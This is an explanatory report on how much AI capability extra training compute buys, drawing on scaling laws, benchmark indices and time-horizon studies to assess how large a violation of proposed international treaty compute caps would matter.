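# How much capability extra training compute buys, and what that means for treaty caps on AI

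## Training compute, treaty caps and what a compute gap is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure central to several treaty drafts, is a million billion billion operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is like the car's speed.

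Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Since 2023, several researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training compute, because they fear AI that humans could not control and want to halt or slow progress toward it. A state may be tempted to exceed the cap, whether by 10%, by a factor of two, or through a hidden project at a hundred times the permitted scale. How much the other parties should worry depends on how much capability the extra compute adds.

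### Counting operations

One way to count starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it does. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token, on average a little less than a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustment takes about four more. So for a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

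C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula is approximate and leaves out some of the computation that long texts require. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

The other way is to work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's duration. An inspector can do this calculation without seeing the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for computing capacity. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At half speed, sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶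 operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At the same rate, one chip contributes about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The hardware figures from here on are this report's own calculations on that basis.

Neither method determines which compute belongs in the total. *The role of compute thresholds* points out that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out the test runs before it and the fine-tuning after it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend this narrow count because it matches the data behind scaling laws and avoids the need to remeasure compute after each round of fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act instead counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic training data. A later study for the European Commission, also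 named *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), leans toward a broad count too. By default, it would include everything that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters, with listed exceptions.

A compute cap also has to define "operation", because computers can do arithmetic on 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and they process shorter numbers faster. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that switching to shorter numbers can't lower a run's count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other lengths. Under a literal reading, a run in 16-bit arithmetic would count as zero FLOP. Under a conversion proportional to length, 10²⁴ of Miotti's operations would equal 2 × 10²⁴ 16-bit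 operations. The definition alone can therefore change the count by a factor of two, which is as large as some of the violations a treaty would be meant to catch.

### Why the drafts cap compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that capping capability directly would be better in principle than capping compute. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it might be too late to contain it. They can estimate training compute in advance, and outsiders can check it because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can locate and monitor.

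Compute caps are of little use unless compute tracks capability, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the drafters would like. Erben and colleagues think the link has weakened because developers now also improve models by letting them reason longer in use and by training them on other models' output. The size of the pretraining run captures neither. They conclude that thresholds work best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and less well for holding a fixed level of capability over time, which is what a treaty ban would have to do.

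A fixed compute cap becomes less effective over time, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, a trend called algorithmic progress. Models that comply with a constant cap would therefore keep getting better. They propose restricting research as well, and the institute argues that compute would be a more reliable guide to capability if algorithms changed little. That seems right, but the cap would then depend on research controls, which are surely harder to verify than chips.

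### What the proposals would limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed. It sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared in advance, approved and monitored |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

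The United States and China would lead the coalition, and inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored run in writing. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a declared facility. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is strict by today's standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The institute estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs around a million dollars. It chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and it admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts.

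Miotti's earlier treaty text also sets its upper limit at 10²⁴, though in a different unit. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers would have to show that they follow safety regulations. Above 10²⁴, the ban would also cover possession and use, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models from before the agreement. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, which is expected to need lowering.

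In July 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation in the form of a story. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of its contributors, describes a deal in which the United States and China move their chips into data centres that each can audit, then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step. The numerical limits are on hardware. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of compute may grow at most fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents (the combined speed of 5 billion H100 chips).

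"Compute cap" can mean a limit on the training compute of any single model or a limit on all the compute a party may have or use for AI, and a party can comply with one limit while breaking the other.

### The compute ratio

The natural measure of a gap is the compute ratio r, which is one party's compute divided by the other's, or by the cap. A run 10% above the cap has r = 1.1.

Ratios of compute matter more than absolute amounts because of the shape of scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute grows. Part of the error is a minimum that no model can go below. The rest, called the reducible error, falls roughly as a power of compute C, in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where a is a small positive number. Multiplying compute by r therefore multiplies the reducible error by r⁻ᵃ, whatever the starting value of C. Going from 10²² to 2 × 10²² FLOP brings the same proportional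 improvement as going from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten thousand times as many extra operations. An extra 10²³ FLOP doubles a run of 10²³, but adds only a tenth to a run of 10²⁴ and a thousandth to a run of 10²⁶.

A 10% excess (r = 1.1) is easy to hide under a low cap but hard to hide under a high one, because the absolute amount of extra compute grows with the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the excess would take 16 H100s 73 days. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would take about 11,700 H100s running for 100 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s.

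### Three kinds of excess

People who worry about violations of a compute cap often have quite different events in mind.

A state may declare a training run and overshoot the cap slightly, using 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP where the cap is 10²⁴. This can happen without cheating, for example if engineers restart a failed run or the two sides disagree about whether some preparatory work counts. Inspectors already know the site, the chips and, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the training code. The dispute is about measurement, and the parties could deal with much of it by agreeing on a margin below the cap.

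A state may instead train a model in secret at several times the cap. At r = 5, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand H100s would finish the run in 58 days. At the institute's price, it would cost roughly five million dollars, a small sum for a government. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that violators would in any case spread the work over many sites. They propose compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This can clear only the chips that inspectors know about.

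The size of a compute gap depends on which lawful model the secret run is compared with. A secret run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses five times the compute allowed for any new lawful model. But it only equals the compute of gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters OpenAI has published for anyone to download, and the ratio to the best model lawfully in use may well be below 1.

The remaining possibility is a hidden project that far exceeds a cap on single training runs but is small compared with the rival's declared compute. Suppose two states each declare 10 million H100-equivalents, and one of them hides another 150,000. If the hidden chips train a single model for 100 days, they deliver about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 1,300 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1.5% of what the rival's declared chips could do in the same 100 days.

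Those quantities are plausible. Plan A allows for about 1.5% of existing chips escaping the inspectors, an estimate that needs its own examination. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's stock at the time, which implies a total of about 22 million. Smugglers were evading export controls, which are presumably easier to evade than treaty inspections would be, so the estimate is better evidence of the scale on which chips can be diverted than of how many a treaty would miss.

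Whether 1,300 or 1.5% matters more depends on the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the rival may use its 10 million chips to run old models but may not train a new one above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it cannot use its hardware advantage to train a better model unless it leaves the agreement. Plan A lets the declared chips keep training models up to a shared ceiling that rises over time, so the hidden project has to outdo a lawful effort with far more compute.

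### Training runs and research compute

Developers use compute both for final training runs and for small-scale experiments with new algorithms, data and training methods. The compute used for experiments is called research compute, and the usual estimates of training compute exclude it. Two states whose largest models used the same training compute (r = 1) can therefore have very unequal research compute.

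In 100 days, a thousand hidden H100s could carry out one training run at 8.5 times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 850 research experiments of 10²² FLOP each. The large run yields one better model, while the experiments may yield a better method that the state can use in every later model. That includes models it trains openly and within the cap, if it can keep inspectors from recognising the technique. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A twofold gap in the compute used for training runs is therefore not equivalent to a twofold gap in research compute, because the first describes how far apart two models are at one moment and the second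 affects how fast that distance changes.

Parties to a treaty need to know how much capability a state would gain by covertly adding 10% to its training compute, or by doubling it. The gain might be large enough that other states would notice and have to respond, or it might be no larger than the ordinary differences between lawful models. If increases this small matter, inspectors must account for compute almost to the percent, which requires intrusive inspections. If they don't, the treaty can allow a fair amount of accounting error, and inspectors can concentrate on finding large hidden stocks of chips.

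## How much a compute gap lowers prediction error

Extra training compute most directly affects loss, a model's average error in predicting text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text. If a model assigned every correct token a probability of 14%, its loss would be −ln 0.14 ≈ 1.97. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

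Scaling laws give the fall in loss for a given increase in training compute. The figures below, for compute ratios of 1.1, 2, 10 and 100, are this report's own calculations from the published parameters.

### Kaplan's law

The first widely used formula came from a team at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that

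L = (C₀/C)^0.050.

L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size and trains efficiently. C₀ is a fitted constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens, but it cancels out in comparisons between runs. Multiplying compute by r multiplies the loss by r^−0.05, so doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966). Ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, and a hundred times by 21%.

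The law can't hold forever, because enough compute would then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten out eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

### The Chinchilla law

Two years later a DeepMind team put the flattening into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

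L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters to capture everything predictable, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

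Compute doesn't appear in the formula, so a further step is needed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out most of the algebra. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing the model's size fixes the number of tokens at D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger model shrinks the second term but enlarges the third, because the same compute now pays for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

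αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

So at the best model size the two error terms keep a fixed ratio to each other, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Putting these back into A/N^α and B/D^β, both terms turn out to shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The reducible loss, L − E, therefore follows a single power law in compute with exponent

a = αβ/(α+β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

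The published parameters were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original team had rounded β too coarsely, and that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the team confirmed. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so a ≈ 0.178.

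| Fall in loss for a compute ratio of | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, total loss | 0.5% | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| Chinchilla, reducible loss | 1.5% | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| Refit, reducible loss | 1.7% | 12% | 34% | 56% |
| Refit, total loss, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The last two rows show the same change. Under the refit, the best model at the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has about 96 billion parameters and is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. Its loss is 1.96, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.14 is reducible. Doubling the compute removes 12% of the reducible part, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token from 14.1% to 14.3%. That probability would reach 15.3% with a hundred times the compute and 16.2% with unlimited compute.

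The percentages for total loss, unlike those for reducible loss, depend on the starting compute. From 10²⁶ FLOP, doubling compute lowers total loss by only 0.4%. All these figures assume that the developer can find fresh text for the larger run.

### Why the returns look poor

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the scaling laws, which helped persuade companies to build ever larger models, show very poor returns on compute. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, then under Kaplan's law it grows as the twentieth root of compute, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required rose that steeply. Ord adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but not how steeply that compute rises as accuracy improves. He also points out that GPT-3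 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that in most fields people would expect a lot from 70 times the resources.

The arithmetic is right, but halving the total loss is a strange target when the loss has a floor. On the refitted law, it is impossible from 10²⁴ FLOP, because even a perfect predictor would only lower the loss from 1.96 to 1.82. Halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90 times the compute on the original Chinchilla exponent and about 49 times on the refit. Ord's factor of 70 falls between the two, so on these laws each of those GPT generations had enough extra compute to cut the reducible loss roughly in half. That is still a large increase, but it is far less than a factor of a million, so the million-fold figure is not a good reason for a treaty's parties to relax about a rival with twice their compute.

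More importantly, a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token, and many tokens are either easy for any decent model or unpredictable for all of them. A small change in the average may therefore reflect a large change on the few tokens where a model has to get a fact or a step of reasoning right.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text. On a collection of web pages, Chinchilla's prediction error was 3.5% lower than Gopher's (0.667 bits per byte against 0.691). Its accuracy was 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning and language tasks. Under the refitted law, the reduction in prediction error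 is roughly what Gopher's developers would have achieved by doubling its compute and using it well. This is only one pair of models, and they also differed in their training algorithm. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, which would make its measured prediction error artificially low.

More recent evidence supports this. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, reports a loss on its internal test of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, a fall of less than a quarter.

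However, models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A state could therefore have a better model than its rival without having a lower loss.

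### What the floor does to extrapolation

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and Chinchilla's 0.154 differ mostly because they describe different quantities. Kaplan's applies to the whole loss, while Chinchilla's applies only to the part above a floor, E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published fits and finds that nearly all of those without a floor give about 0.05. Chinchilla's own data do too if E is left out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) finds that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

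*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains another difference: Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and the compute used on them, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted everything. Such counting choices matter less than the floor, but on Ferbach and colleagues' own runs, switching between the two conventions changes the fitted exponent from 0.065 to 0.074.

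Researchers can't observe the floor, E, directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends. The bend is slight, which makes the estimate imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of the reducible loss that their law predicts at 10²⁴ FLOP and about half of what it predicts at 10²⁶.

Ferbach and colleagues show how much this uncertainty can affect extrapolated losses. They fitted the same runs, the largest of which used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under different limits on the floor. The fitted exponent was 0.048 with a floor near zero and 0.074 with a floor of about 1.05. The two curves differ by only about 0.01 nats at the scale of the largest run, but by 0.13 nats when extended to 10²⁴ FLOP, where the predicted losses are 1.77 and 1.90.

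The effect of a single doubling is easier to estimate. Near the largest run, a doubling lowers prediction error by 0.08 nats on the first curve and 0.07 on the second, even though one exponent is 1.5 times the other. At 10²⁴, the reductions are 0.06 and 0.04 nats. An exponent means little without its floor, and converting a modest compute ratio into a change in prediction error is much safer near the scale of real runs than extrapolating far beyond it.

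The public data behind the Chinchilla law come from runs of up to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 300 times less than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The main check at larger scale was the Chinchilla model itself. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed some curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the law by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The law fits the whole dataset well, but its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows.

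OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Developers who tightly control their own training method can evidently extrapolate across large compute gaps, but outsiders using someone else's published exponent can't do so as reliably.

### Whether an exponent carries over to another recipe

A training recipe is the architecture, data, training algorithm and settings used to train a model. The available fits that include a floor come from quite different recipes, and their exponents vary by nearly a factor of three.

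| Fit | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer models | 0.212 | 14% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 0.178 | 12% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.154 | 10% |
| GPT-4 project, read off a graph by Ferbach and colleagues | 0.120 | 8% |
| Ferbach and colleagues, own runs | 0.074 | 5% |

Part of the spread again comes from the floors, and part is probably real. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on artificial text, the exponent for model size rose steadily as the process generating the text got simpler. Switching from one collection of web text to another may change the exponents much less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs on a different collection, with α and β constrained to be equal, and found 0.353 for both. That implies a compute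 exponent of 0.176, almost the same as the refit's.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also makes a theoretical case that the exponents hardly vary. It argues that error is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time and to a network's width and depth, and that the recipe changes only the constant factors. If width and depth grow together and training time grows with the number of tokens, α and β are both 1/3 and the compute exponent is 1/6 (about 0.17), which is close to the Chinchilla refit. But there is less evidence for the width and depth terms than for the training time term, so I would not base a treaty margin on this result.

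The evidence favours fixed exponents when the training algorithm changes. Ferbach and colleagues compared five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. They used a formula with two power-law terms, one for the steep early gains and one for the slow later ones. The exponent for the later gains was 0.029 or 0.030 for every optimiser. A better optimiser lowered the whole error curve without making it noticeably steeper, so its effect was like multiplying compute by a constant.

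A better optimiser can easily lower loss more than a small violation of a cap does. The standard optimiser needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the best new one to reach the same loss. If that saving holds at larger scale, a state that trains at the cap with the better optimiser gets a lower loss than one that exceeds the cap by 10% with the standard optimiser.

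## How much capability 2x, 10x and 100x compute buys

At a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, doubling training compute lowers prediction error by about 0.8%. To judge what the better model can do, a treaty's parties also need to know how performance on tasks rises with compute. Two research groups have estimated this by comparing models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Their results suggest that a model trained with twice the compute can handle tasks roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. With ten times the compute, it can handle tasks about 3 to 4 times as long, and with a hundred times, 8 to 17 times as long.

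### A common scale for benchmarks

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because each one distinguishes only between models within a narrow range of capability. Models below that range all score near 0%, and models above it all score near 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that

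score = σ(α(C − D)).

In this formula C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, not compute and data as in the scaling laws. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

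The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. That is enough because the pairings overlap. If an old and a middling model have both taken an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test, the fit can place the old and new models on one scale although they share no test. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

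Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### From compute to the capability score

Newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods, so a line drawn through all models would credit compute with the effect of both. To isolate compute, Ho and colleagues looked for families of models that share algorithms and data, and fitted

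C = k ln F + b

within each family. F is training compute, b reflects the quality of the recipe, and k is the slope that matters here. Multiplying compute by r raises the capability score by k ln r, whatever the starting point.

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The slope was 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with a mean of 0.168. At the mean, doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 units, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A hundred times the compute adds 0.77 units, roughly three quarters of that distance. They distrust the low figure for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to leave it out.

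### From the capability score to time horizon

Time horizon is easier to interpret than a bare capability score such as 2.65. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by timing people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then having models attempt the same tasks.

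Ho and colleagues took the models that had both measures, used about 60% of them to fit a line from capability score to the logarithm of time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). In minutes, it is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

which gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Substituting k ln F + b for C gives

time horizon ∝ F^(3.69k).

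The exponent is the compute elasticity, the percentage change in time horizon for a 1% change in training compute with the method held fixed. The mean slope gives an exponent of 3.69 × 0.168 ≈ 0.62, and the lowest and highest family slopes give 0.44 and 0.74.

### A more direct estimate

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) related time horizon directly to compute instead of using the common scale. They did this within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting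 for those starting levels, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The points levelled off at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because of how Meta had scaled its models. All the Llama 3.1 models trained on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model can't use that much text efficiently, so much of its compute brought little benefit, while the 405-billion-parameter model wasted much less. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The fit improved to 94.9%, and the elasticity was about 0.454.

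They also have a theoretical reason to expect a constant elasticity. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute both grew exponentially. If algorithmic progress depends mainly on the compute that developers spend on experiments, these trends imply that time horizon grows as a power of effective compute. That premise is disputable because it gives researchers' labour no separate role.

When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity change with scale, the fit improved again, to 97.2%, and the elasticity fell as compute grew. They regard this as weak evidence. If the elasticity does fall, assuming a constant one slightly overstates how much capability a hundredfold increase in compute adds, and a doubling adds less under a high cap than under a low one.

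### The conversion table

The table applies both estimates to a range of compute ratios. The multipliers are this report's own calculations, using r^0.454 for Whitfill and colleagues and r^(3.69k) for Ho and colleagues. The last column uses Epoch AI's observation that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon.

| Compute ratio | Time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, Ho and colleagues, mean k | Range, k = 0.12 to 0.20 | ECI points, mean k |
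|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | × 1.04 | × 1.06 | 1.04–1.07 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | × 1.20 | × 1.29 | 1.20–1.35 | 1.8 |
| 2 | × 1.37 | × 1.54 | 1.36–1.67 | 3 |
| 10 | × 2.8 | × 4.2 | 2.8–5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | × 8.1 | × 17 | 7.7–30 | 21 |

Suppose the best lawful model has a time horizon of four hours, and a rival secretly exceeds the compute cap. To double that time horizon, the rival needs between 3 and 5 times the compute. If it exceeds the cap by 10%, it gets a model that can handle tasks 10 to 15 minutes longer. With twice the compute, the time horizon is about five and a half to six hours. With ten times the compute it is 11 to 17 hours, and with a hundred times it is 32 to 70 hours.

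The two estimates agree better than they appear to in the table. For Llama 3.1, the only family in both studies, Ho and colleagues' slope implies an elasticity of 0.44, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454. The higher multipliers come from the older Llama and Llama 2 families.

One reason to prefer the lower column is that Ho and colleagues used each model's actual compute, without correcting for inefficient training. Between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, actual compute rises 53-fold, but the efficient equivalent rises about 90-fold on the original Chinchilla parameters and about 270-fold on the refit. Spreading the same capability gain over these larger ratios lowers the elasticity for that family by 12% or 29%, respectively. A similar bias probably affects the older families, because developers often train several sizes of model on much the same text. For a state that scales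 its model and its data together, a factor of 1.4 per doubling of compute looks like a better central guess than 1.54.

### Slopes across mixed models

Epoch AI plotted scores on individual benchmarks against training compute for models from many developers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter. If the trends are straight lines on a logarithmic compute scale, doubling compute adds 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on MATH Level 5, while 10% more compute adds 0.5 and 0.7.

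These slopes reflect differences in algorithms, data and fine-tuning as well as compute. For example, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's tests, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% despite using about twenty times as much compute. The trends also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch has no compute estimates for them.

This mixing could bias the result in either direction. If newer models tend to be larger, some of the gain from better methods is attributed to compute, and the slope comes out too steep. But newer small models trained with better methods raise the low end of the line and flatten it. Within the Llama 3.1 family, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters took 4.8 times the compute and raised the GPQA Diamond score from 45% to 51%. That is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the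 sampling error on the 6-point difference is nearly 4 points, so this comparison can't show whether 12 points per tenfold is too high.

The closest 2026 evidence is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, to training compute, with statistical controls for the developer and for three release periods. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that starts at 50% would therefore score 69% with ten times the compute, 56% with twice the compute and just under 51% with 10% more. For small ratios, these gains are about as modest as Epoch's, so the raw slopes are probably not wildly wrong.

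Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same major developer and after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from specialised models not designed to do well on a general exam. Even so, a twofold difference in training compute is small beside the ordinary variation in how well developers use it, so a state that secretly uses twice the compute a treaty allows can't be sure of ending up with the better model.

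### Few families, and old ones

The table depends on four families of open models, one of which is in both studies. Few families qualify because a within-family slope requires both training compute figures and results for small models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's announcement of the index, explains that compute figures are much rarer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that Epoch has fewer results for small models because it gives priority to testing frontier models.

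The age of these models is less of a problem for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because that cap lies within the range of training compute they cover. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest Llama 3.1 model about 4 × 10²⁵. The loss formulas have to be extrapolated to reach the same cap, since their public data stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be well outside the range of the Llama models too.

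The greater worry is that training methods have changed since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scores 0.74 units above GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' scale. At the mean slope, that gap would correspond to about 80 times the compute, yet the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss.

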